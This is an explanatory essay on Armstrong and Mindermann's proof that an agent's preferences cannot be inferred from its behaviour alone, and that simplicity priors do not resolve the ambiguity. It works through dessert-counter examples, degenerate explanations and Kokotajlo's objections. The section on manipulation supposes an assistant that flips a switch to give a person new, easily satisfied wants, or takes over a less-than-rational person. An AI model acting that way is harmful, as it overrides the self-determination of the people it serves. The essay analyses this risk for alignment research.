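# Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring the preferences of irrational agents

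## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward function, a rule that attaches a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works for chess, where the programmer can award 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but much less well for cleaning a table, because nobody knows which numbers to assign. In IRL, the observer instead looks for a reward function that would explain how people behave. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method to machine learning in 2000. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

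People do not behave optimally. They overeat, put off their tax returns and misjudge odds, and these errors are systematic, not random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences from its behaviour without knowing how rational the agent is. They proved that the observer can infer nothing, even with complete knowledge of the behaviour, without assuming something about the agent's rationality. They posted a first version in December 2017 as *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, and the paper appeared under its new title in 2018 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The new title refers to their further claim that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

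### What a reward function is for

A machine that only has to do what people already do doesn't need a reward function. It can learn directly which action goes with which situation, which is called imitation learning. Economists similarly distinguish models that summarise behaviour from models that recover the preferences behind it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields in its title and gives a Danish example of what the second kind of model can do. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there was little past variation from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. Economists estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax, then computed what they would do under taxes the country had never tried. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can also be used to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and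 Rust describe what they believe to be its largest published application, in which engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

The second use is the one that matters here. An assistant might be meant to pursue the same ends as the person it learns from without making the same mistakes. It would have to keep the person's preferences and discard their way of acting on them, so it must be able to tell the two apart.

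Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism explicitly separates what an agent wants from how it plans. They begin with a world model that has no rewards, only a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state and represents what the agent wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) is what someone with wants R would do if they planned in manner p. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its irrationality, including biases, weak will and bad arithmetic. A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if they produce the observed policy, that is, if p(R) = π.

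Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every state, including states that never come up. No real observer knows this much. The assumption favours the view that preferences can be inferred from behaviour, since anything the full policy leaves undetermined is also left undetermined by a finite record of choices.

### Three dessert counters

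Suppose a person passes three dessert counters and can take cake or fruit at each. The cake is in view at the first and third counters and in a cupboard at the second. The person takes cake, then fruit, then cake. These three choices are the person's entire policy.

On one reading, the person values fruit at 1 and cake at 0, perhaps for health reasons, but gives in whenever cake is in view. This reading is the intended pair, meaning the compatible pair that people would judge a reasonable account of the person's wants and biases. The table shows how several ways of choosing dessert for this person score under the intended reward.

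| Who chooses | Counter 1 (cake in view) | Counter 2 (cake hidden) | Counter 3 (cake in view) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, or an exact copy | cake | fruit | cake | 1 |
| A maximiser of the intended reward | fruit | fruit | fruit | 3 |
| A maximiser of the negated reward | cake | cake | cake | 0 |

An assistant with the right reward function triples the person's score, but one with the opposite reward function does worse than if it had copied the person.

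Other pairs of planner and reward function fit the person's choices equally well. Perhaps the person loves cake, doesn't care about fruit, and forgets to ask about desserts that are out of sight. This planner picks the best dessert in view, which yields cake, fruit, cake. The reward function in this pair is the negation of the intended one, apart from an added constant that changes no choice. Or perhaps the person makes no mistakes and wants cake when it is on display and fruit when it is not. An assistant that maximised this last reward function would just copy the person's choices and score 1.

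Every compatible pair of planner and reward function predicts the same three choices, so an assistant that only imitates the person can use any of them. The pairs lead to different choices once the assistant replaces the person's planner with a better one.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is fully general, so the problem does not depend on choosing an ambiguous case like that of the cake lover and the fruit lover, who are both recognisable people.

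**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. And for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* For the first part, let p be the planner that ignores its input and returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. The second part only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π. ∎

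A planner that ignores its input describes someone whose wants have no influence on their conduct. Hardly anyone would accept that as an account of a person, but rejecting it requires knowledge of what people are like, which the policy does not contain. The theorem also does not depend on total indifference. A planner that is perfectly rational for every reward function except R, and returns π for R alone, serves just as well. To exclude such planners, the observer has to assume something about which ones are credible. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Armstrong worked, wrote in its plain-language summary that no unique pairing can be learned if the person might have any values or biases at all.

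Armstrong and Mindermann measure how much an assistant could lose by guessing the wrong reward function as regret, the shortfall in reward between a policy and the best possible policy for the same reward function. They take their bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be faulty. Applied to planners, the argument pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the most reward that any policy can collect under R, let m be the least, and let V be what the assistant's policy collects. Under R the assistant's regret is M − V. Under −R the best attainable total is −m and the assistant collects −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets always add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Applying this to the R for which M − m is largest shows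 that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have.

If a planner p and a reward R are compatible with the behaviour π, then so is their mirror image, −p and −R. The planner −p flips the sign of its input and then proceeds as p would, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The original proof, by Everitt and colleagues, uses a corruption function in place of the planner. It replaces the true reward R with 1 − R and adjusts the corruption so that the machine observes the same signal.

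At the dessert counters, with rewards between 0 and 1, the greatest possible regret is 3 and the bound is 1.5. An assistant that tosses a fair coin at each counter achieves this bound, because it loses at most half a point per counter on average, whichever reward function is right. No amount of observation can therefore reduce the worst-case regret below what the coin achieves. This result concerns only the worst case among all reward functions. It does not imply that assistants will usually do this badly, or that a person is as likely to want R as −R. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since they had allowed every conceivable relation between the true reward and the observed one. They took it as a reason to specify that relation, and there is the same reason to specify the planner.

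### Likelihoods, and Hume

An observer who reasons with probabilities rather than worst cases still needs assumptions about how the agent plans. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function R given the policy π is proportional to P(π|R) × P(R). The observer can choose P(R), the prior over what the agent wants, but P(π|R) depends on how the agent plans. For example, the probability that someone who prefers fruit takes cake, fruit, cake depends on how that person turns preferences into choices. Formally, P(π|R) is the total probability, given R, of the planners p for which p(R) = π, so it is undefined until the observer assigns probabilities to planners.

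Suppose every function from reward functions to policies is equally likely to be the person's planner. There are eight possible policies at the three counters, so P(π|R) is one in eight for every R, and observing the policy does not change the prior over reward functions. IRL researchers usually avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better actions with exponentially higher probability. This makes the likelihood well defined by adding information about the planner that the behaviour does not provide.

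Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to David Hume's point about "is" and "ought", that no set of statements about how things are entails a statement about how they ought to be. The comparison fits best when we call a choice a mistake, such as the cake at counter 1, because we are then judging the choice by a standard, and a policy contains choices but no standards. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call the missing premises normative assumptions. One could still think that such assumptions are easy to find, since people constantly make them about each other. Armstrong does not regard the result as a reason to abandon IRL. He told a reader who had taken it that way that he wanted to get around the impossibility result and make IRL work.

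### Ambiguities that more observation can cure

Inverse reinforcement learning had ambiguities long before researchers considered irrational agents. Ng and Russell treated what they called degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Researchers have found remedies for much of this ambiguity, so it matters whether the ambiguity that comes from irrationality is the same one.

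Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of this ambiguity. The first is that different reward functions can represent the same preferences. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change how an optimal agent acts in any environment. These differences are harmless, like counting in cents instead of dollars, because an assistant that recovered either version would help equally well. A reward function that is the same everywhere is a separate problem, because it makes every policy optimal and no experiment can exclude it. The second cause is that the observer has seen too little. Each observed policy eliminates the reward functions under which it would not have been optimal, and a policy from a new environment eliminates more. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter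 who can freely choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a small number of experiments, growing logarithmically, to recover everything except the harmless differences.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that two environments are enough to identify the reward under certain conditions. Their agent earns a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices random, so it follows a version of Boltzmann rationality that takes the future into account. In a single environment with n states and k actions, the reward function has nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones. That leaves n numbers, one for the long-run value of each state, that more data from the same environment cannot determine. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit: expert behaviour determines the reward only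 up to a potential that depends on the state.

A second environment, or a second discount rate (how steeply the agent marks down later rewards), adds a second set of equations. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if these equations leave no freedom except in added constants. For such a pair, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the agent has the same reward function both times, that this function depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent acts optimally, counting the bonus, in both environments. It also assumes that the observer knows λ, the discount rates and the dynamics.

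The requirement about λ already involves a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, points out that rescaling the reward can be undetectable if the noise is rescaled with it. An agent that cares twice as much and is twice as noisy acts just like the original. Changing the reward and the planner together is harmless here because only the units change. With unrestricted planners, it can reverse the reward function without changing the agent's behaviour.

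Observing the person in more environments need not resolve this ambiguity. We can treat any number of environments as regions of one large state space, and the person's conduct across all of them as a single policy, so Theorem 1 still applies. At the dessert counters, for example, we could tell the person that there is cake in the cupboard. If they still take fruit, forgetfulness looks like a poor explanation, and most people would conclude that they prefer fruit after all. But the same choice also fits a cake lover who fails to act on spoken information, or a rational person who wants cake only when it is on display. These explanations may well be less credible, but that is a judgement about planners, and it did not come from the policy.

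An observer who assumes the person is rational would not notice a problem. Further trials would keep confirming that the person prefers cake when it is in view, and the estimate would stabilise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that if the agent does not follow the assumed decision model, the method still yields a well-defined reward, which need not be the agent's own. If no single reward function fitted the choices in all the environments, the observer would know that the assumption was false, but a good fit does not show that it is true.

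### Was this person manipulated?

Suppose the owner of the second counter takes the cake out of the cupboard and puts it on display, and the person now takes cake. The owner may have tempted the person into acting against their wishes, or helped them get something they wanted. Armstrong gives a similar example in the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider can press a third, X. H begins by pressing B(0) and switches to the other button each time the outsider presses X. That is H's entire algorithm, so there is nothing more to learn about how H works.

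Armstrong offers three natural candidates for what H wants. H may want B(0) pressed as often as possible, in which case X resembles coercive brain surgery. H may want B(1) pressed, in which case the first press of X releases H from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or H may want whichever button it is pressing at the time, so that X changes what gives H pleasure and H is rational throughout. The observer's complete knowledge of H is compatible with all three.

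One reader objected that the framework does not apply to something as simple as H, since a retractable pen also has a button that changes what it does, and nobody asks about the pen's values. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially unexamined ones, behave like H in that considerations of doubtful relevance sway them. The objection is somewhat persuasive for H, which does no identifiable planning, but less so for people. Anyone can be drugged, pressured or operated on, so everyone has something like a button X. Armstrong concludes that anyone who can be changed at all counts as less than fully rational.

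An appendix to the 2018 paper restates the same structure in terms of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann add a switch to every state. When the switch is off, the person follows their usual policy. When it is on, they follow a policy that maximises a different reward function, chosen by the assistant. Three pairs of planner and reward function fit the person's full policy, which covers both conditions. In the first, the person is always rational but wants different things when the switch is on. In the second, their wants stay the same and the switch overrides them. In the third, the switch changes their wants and disables their rationality, but by coincidence they still do exactly what the new wants require. Only the fourth combination, in which neither their wants nor their rationality changes, predicts their behaviour incorrectly.

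If the observer already has the intended reward function, they can use regret to test for manipulation. An assistant overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own policy scores badly by that reward. But the test has no natural zero, so an assistant that fails to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them, because it leaves them with regret. Uncertainty about the reward function adds a danger, because an assistant that gives even a small probability to the possibility that the switch changes what the person wants may find it worthwhile to flip it and pick new wants that are very easy to satisfy. And if the person was less than rational to begin with, the assistant gains in any case by taking over, because it can turn them into a perfect maximiser of their original reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism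 does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which are presumably what most people would want to protect.

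## Why preferring simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity

After Theorem 1, the observer still needs probabilities for planners. Occam's razor, the principle that simple explanations deserve more weight than complicated ones, could supply them. It is appealing because the observer doesn't have to decide in advance whether people are forgetful, weak-willed or rational. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong recalls thinking at first that it might help. He and Mindermann later proved that some useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In a report published by NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer called this part of their paper its "main novel and impactful contribution".

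### The usual escape from "no free lunch"

Researchers in machine learning had already used the razor against a similar problem. In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method of learning succeeds without assumptions. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version for a learner that is given the correct labels of some items and has to predict the others. If all possible labellings are equally likely, the known labels carry no information about the rest. With two labels, every learner is then wrong about the remaining items half the time on average. Similarly, suppose an observer at the dessert counters thinks all eight policies are equally likely and has seen the person take cake, then fruit. Two policies remain, one ending in cake and one in fruit, and the observer has no reason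 to expect one more than the other.

Lattimore and Hutter object to weighting all labellings equally. On that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow. They prove that some learners beat chance if simple labellings get more weight, though possibly only by a little. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) adds evidence that real data are simple. At most one in 512 bit strings has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, but Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to greatly compress the labels of standard image collections.

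In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) studied the search for the maximum of an unknown function. They found that a simplicity prior gives some search methods an advantage, but that under weak assumptions no computable method does much better than random search. Armstrong and Mindermann cite this work for the general practice of answering no free lunch theorems with a simplicity prior, and they ask whether the same answer works for preferences.

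### Measuring simplicity

To prove results about simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits. A simplicity prior gives an object of complexity K a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

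No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every object. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the classic argument. If some program could compute K, a short program could search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a large bound B, and print it. That short program would describe the string in fewer than B bits, which is a contradiction. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore compare the complexities of pairs without calculating them, by turning a program for one pair into a slightly longer program for another.

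A string's complexity also depends on the programming language. As Bédard explains, the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string, but this constant can be large. Müller gives a drastic example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Given an ordinary language and a string of a million random bits, we can define a new language in which the program "0" prints that string and every other program is an old one with a "1" in front. The string's complexity then drops from about a million bits to one. Müller tried to exclude such languages in a principled way, on the idea that unnatural ones should be hard to emulate, but proved that the method fails.

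The choice of language has a limited effect on prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the choice as a big open question, but states that switching languages changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence only by a constant.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs mechanically from the policy π, without using any knowledge of the person. They call these pairs degenerate.

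- The indifferent pair (p_π, 0) combines the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which ignores its input, with a reward of zero for everything.
- The greedy pair (p_g, R_π) combines a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for doing anything else.
- The anti-greedy pair (−p_g, −R_π) combines a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with the negative of R_π.

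At the dessert counters, all three planners must produce cake, fruit, cake. The table gives the rewards, the planner's choices, and what an AI would choose if it maximised the reward itself. The last column gives the AI's score under the intended reward, which is 1 for fruit and 0 for cake.

| Pair | Reward at counters 1 and 3 | Reward at counter 2 | Planner's choices | AI's choices | AI's score |
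|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | cake 0, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit 0 | cake, fruit, cake | anything | 0 to 3 |
| Greedy | cake 1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit 1 | cake, fruit, cake | cake, fruit, cake | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | cake −1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit −1 | cake, fruit, cake | fruit, cake, fruit | 2 |

An AI given the zero reward has no reason to do anything for the person. Given R_π, it copies the person's conduct, mistakes included. Given −R_π, it does the opposite of whatever the person would do. That works better than copying here only because this person chooses wrongly at two of the three counters, and most conduct is not mistaken so often. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich. On the anti-greedy account, they would rather have stabbed themselves, and on the indifferent account, they did not mind either way.

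The greedy planner ignores future rewards, but it is still optimal for R_π because it collects 1 at every step, and no policy can collect more. The greedy pair is therefore the interpretation described earlier in which the person makes no mistakes.

### Why no compatible pair is much simpler

The proof uses six basic operations, each of which takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language:

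- f1(p) = (p, 0) adds the zero reward to a planner.
- f2(R) = (p_g, R) adds the greedy planner to a reward function.
- f3(p, R) = p(R) runs a planner on a reward function and returns the policy.
- f4(p, R) = (−p, −R) negates both members of a pair.
- f5(π) = p_π makes the indifferent planner from a policy.
- f6(π) = R_π makes the reward for following a policy.

The greedy planner in f2, for example, needs only a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far. Armstrong and Mindermann chain the basic operations into four composite ones, here with the steps in order of execution:

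- F1 applies f3, f5 and f1, so that (p, R) → π → p_π → (p_π, 0).
- F2 applies f3, f6 and f2, so that (p, R) → π → R_π → (p_g, R_π).
- F3 does the same as F2 and then applies f4, which gives (−p_g, −R_π).
- F4 is f4 alone.

F1, F2 and F3 all begin with f3, which keeps only a pair's policy. The weak-willed fruit lover and the forgetful cake lover have the same policy (cake, fruit, cake), so the remaining steps to each degenerate pair are the same whichever we start from.

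The F-complexity of a language L is the most that any of these four operations can add to the complexity of a pair. In symbols, it is the maximum of K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) over all pairs (p, R) and all four F_i. A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c.

**Proposition 7.** If L is c-reasonable, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair compatible with π.

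*Proof.* Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair. Because p(R) = π, F1 turns it into the indifferent pair, F2 into the greedy pair and F3 into the anti-greedy pair. In a c-reasonable language, none of these operations adds more than c bits. ∎

Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 50. Then each degenerate pair takes at most 10,050 bits, and at least 10,000 because it is also compatible. Fifty bits is a small part of 10,000, but under a prior that halves with every bit, a pair that is 50 bits longer is 2^50 times less probable.

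The razor works with labels but not here, because it helps to find a compact description of what a person does without giving any reason to divide that behaviour into wants and mistakes as people would. It rules out a list of the person's choices if a short rule, such as "cake when cake is in view", generates them all. But a degenerate pair can contain the short rule too. Every compatible pair has to contain the policy in some form, since f3 extracts it, and the degenerate pairs contain almost nothing else.

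Some c exists for every language, because a fixed routine adds at most a fixed number of bits. The substantive assumption is that c is small. The reviewer quoted above, who had read an earlier draft with a similar constant, complained that it could be large and that the paper should give an upper bound. The final version does not give one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its c is one that "we feel is intuitively low enough".

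They also concede that the result fails for contrived languages. Müller's trick produces one by making "0" the program for the intended pair and adding a "1" to the front of every other program. The intended pair now takes one bit and the degenerate pairs still take about 10,000, so Proposition 7 holds only with a c of roughly that size. In this language the razor selects the intended pair, but nobody could design the language without already knowing that pair.

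### The opposite reward is about as simple

Every compatible pair (p, R) has a compatible mirror image, (−p, −R), and the two extra minus signs barely affect complexity.

**Proposition 8.** If L is c-reasonable and (p, R) is compatible with π, then the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits.

*Proof.* F4 turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), so the mirror image is at most c bits more complex than the original. Applying F4 to the mirror image restores the original, so the original is at most c bits more complex than the mirror image. ∎

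This holds for every compatible pair, however complex, including the intended one. If the weak-willed fruit lover takes 12,000 bits, the mirror image takes between 11,950 and 12,050. Even if someone found a good reason to exclude all three degenerate pairs, and the razor then led to the intended pair, a pair with the opposite reward function would still lie within 50 bits of it. An assistant that maximised that reward would serve cake at all three counters.

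### Why further observation cannot decide

In ordinary prediction, a poor prior does limited damage because false hypotheses eventually predict something that doesn't happen. Observation can't rule out compatible pairs this way, because they all give the observed policy probability 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if one makes the evidence more probable than the other. If two compatible pairs have complexities K₁ and K₂, their odds therefore stay at the prior value of 2^(K₂ − K₁) to 1, however long the observer watches.

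The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would put it. No experiment could favour one theory over the other. This is harmless in physics, where either theory can be used to make predictions, but not with preferences, because an AI will act differently depending on which account of them it uses.

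A reader in the comments gave coffee and heroin as examples. An AI might conclude that a daily coffee drinker would prefer to go without coffee and drinks it because of some limitation. It might also conclude that people who have never tried heroin want it and are making a mistake by abstaining, since after trying it they would behave like people who want it. With a suitable model of irrationality, either account fits the behaviour exactly. Most people would accept the first and be horrified by the second, but the difference lies in what they classify as a mistake.

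### Counting running time as well

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, asks what good a small program is if it takes the life of the universe to produce its output. The greedy pair seems open to this objection, because its planner must compare the rewards of all available actions, and computing R_π for any action means running the whole policy. The policy runs twice at each counter when there are two desserts, and it would run a million times if there were a million possible actions.

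Two measures of complexity, Kt and KT, include running time. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, while KT adds the running time itself. According to Allender's *Ker-I Ko and the Study of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Leonid Levin developed Kt in the early 1970s. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt both measures to pairs by adding the lengths of the planner's and reward's programs to the time the planner takes to run on that reward (or, for Kt, the logarithm of that time). A millionfold slowdown adds only about 20 bits under Kt, but under KT it could put the greedy pair far above the minimum.

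Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 10 extends Proposition 7 to both measures, though they only sketch the proof. The indifferent pair needs no new assumption, because its planner does not use the reward and so takes about as long to run as the policy alone.

For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a planner can receive a reward function's source code, not just its values. They write the program for R_π in a recognisable format, as a wrapper around the program for π. The modified greedy planner checks whether its input has this format. If it does, the planner extracts the program for π and runs it once; otherwise, it compares the actions as usual. It always makes the same choices as the greedy planner, and on R_π it is nearly as fast as the policy. A complexity measure that ranks pairs by their least complex programs cannot exclude this shortcut, even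 though it looks like a cheat. Without the source-code assumption, the indifferent pair still has close to the minimum complexity.

Other proposals limit the complexity of one member of the pair. If only the reward has to be simple, the indifferent pair is preferred, because no reward is simpler than zero. If only the planner has to be simple, the greedy and anti-greedy pairs do very well, because all their complexity is in the rewards. Requiring the planner and reward to be comparably complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can then mix them, using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest. At the dessert counters, such a planner might take cake whenever it is in view and otherwise maximise a reward that is 1 for fruit at the second counter and 0 for everything else. This resembles the intended pair, except that the person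 no longer cares about fruit at counters 1 and 3, where an assistant could have helped. They add that most such suggestions they had heard came from a wish to avoid the result, not from a principled view of planners and rewards.

Rohin Shah, who introduced a repost of Armstrong's blog post, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to arbitrary forms of regularisation, the techniques machine learning researchers use to penalise complicated models. Shah thinks the argument suggests that those would fail too.

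Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum complexity, but it does not establish how complex the intended pair is. The proof allows the intended pair to be within that range too, or even to be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, which they state separately as Conjecture 9.

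## Is the intended explanation really more complex?

Conjecture 9 states that, for a human policy π and a reasonable programming language, the complexity of the intended pair is not close to the minimum among the pairs compatible with π. If this is false, Occam's razor could still succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for the conjecture mostly qualitative. They have no formal definition of a reasonable pair, and they think anyone who had one would probably have solved the whole problem, since an algorithm could then search for the pair that best fits the definition.

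### Three arguments for the conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with how detailed human irrationality is. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A pair that describes anchoring properly has to capture how large the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most prone to it. A planner and a reward function together determine the regret in every state. At the dessert counters the intended pair gives regrets of 1, 0 and 1, but for a real person it gives a regret for each of an enormous range of situations. The degenerate pairs give almost no such information. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply no regret anywhere, and the anti-greedy pair implies a loss of exactly one point at every step.

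A complicated pair might still follow from an equally complicated policy. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that someone who knows the policy must still make many choices, and that people make them differently. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect how people assess their own values. A decomposition therefore contains information about the person who made it and how they were asked.

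Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to the intended pair, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years. Economists' theory of revealed preference offers an explicit rule, but it assumes that people behave rationally, which implies that anyone who fails to do something achievable wanted to fail. They call this record of failure indicative, but not a proof.

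Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft assumed that information about biases is complex even given the policy. A NeurIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification, but found their later explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without having any human perform a task. The published version states the assumption as a conjecture. Its "informal simplicity theorem" still includes the claim that degenerate pairs are simpler than the intended one, so only part of the theorem has a proof.

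### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his AI forecasts, accepted that the degenerate pairs are simple but denied that the three arguments show the intended pair to be more complex. He proposed the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the shortest program for generating a person's policy happens to work by applying the intended planner to the intended reward function. Because the degenerate pairs contain the policy, their shortest programs would then contain the intended pair plus some extra code, so applying Occam's razor would yield the intended pair.

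Kokotajlo then responded to each argument. He argued that the intended pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, since a messy brain in a varied environment will produce a complex policy. Every way of generating the policy, not just the intended pair, contains more information than the policy itself. Physicists haven't completed their theories either, and few people take that as evidence against Occam's razor.

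A standard identity from information theory helps to show what is in dispute. Let π\* be the shortest program for the policy. Since a short routine computes the policy from the intended pair (p, R), we have, up to a small constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π\*).

The last term is the length of the shortest program that turns π\* into the intended pair. This term is large if the conjecture is true and close to zero if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. The details of anchoring make K(p, R) large, but they are not evidence that the last term is large unless someone shows that π\* doesn't already contain them.

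The argument from culture is more relevant, because it concerns choices that remain once we know the policy. But specifying those choices may not take many bits. If a short program could list a thousand equally defensible pairs, picking one would take only about ten more bits. A gap of 2,000 bits would require about 2,000 independent yes-or-no judgements that neither the policy nor a short rule determines. Human bias is intricate enough that this is possible, but nobody has counted the judgements.

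Armstrong answered Kokotajlo with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture and a blank page, while another unpacks into the same picture and a second, elaborate picture. If both files are as small as possible and the two pictures are at least somewhat independent, the second file must be larger. The shared picture represents the policy, and the elaborate one represents the information about biases that only the intended pair contains.

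Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question. If his hypothesis is true, the pictures are not independent in the relevant sense, because the smallest file for the policy already contains everything needed to draw the other picture. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the biases from the policy, but said that this claim needs support and that the failure to find such a construction so far counts against it. The compressed-file argument thus depends on the argument from past failures. Those failures are weak evidence, since nobody has ever been able to search through short programs for a complete human policy.

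### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists look for laws L and initial conditions C that generate everything that happens, E, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs also satisfy this equation. The initial conditions could be empty while the laws list E, or the initial conditions could be E itself while the laws do nothing. Both pairs are only slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Kokotajlo thinks that if the three arguments show that the razor fails to pick out the intended account of a person, they should also show that it fails to pick out the true laws.

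Several readers answered that physicists mostly want predictions, which any pair that generates E can provide, whereas an assistant needs R by itself. Kokotajlo responded that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. If the laws are just a list of actual events, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the laws would imply, for example, that posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been harmless.

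One reader suggested giving a sequence predictor the past data plus a video of the codes going online and having it predict what comes next, which requires no split into laws and conditions. Another commenter agreed that the razor alone would probably not find laws suitable for such questions, but still thought physics differed from human preferences. This commenter said physics may work by simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions, but would be "astonished" if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

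Kokotajlo has a similar doubt about his own hypothesis. He suspects that the simplest generator of someone's behaviour will have many components, and that people will then have to argue about which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. This seems a better reason to doubt the hypothesis than the complexity of anchoring.

He also gives a case in which simplicity does seem to guide our judgement. Someone professes concern for the poor but donates little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective causes. We could say that they care about the poor and add several excuses for how they give, or we could say that they want others to think they care. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would take this as a reason to believe it.

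### What a few bits are worth

In the earlier example, the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and each degenerate pair takes at most 10,050. If the intended pair takes 12,000 bits, each degenerate pair is at least 2^1,950 times more probable under the simplicity prior. If the intended pair is the simplest, at 10,000 bits, it may be more probable than the degenerate pairs. A degenerate pair of 10,010 bits would then be 1,024 times less probable than the intended pair, even though a ten-bit gap is well within what Armstrong and Mindermann call comparable complexity.

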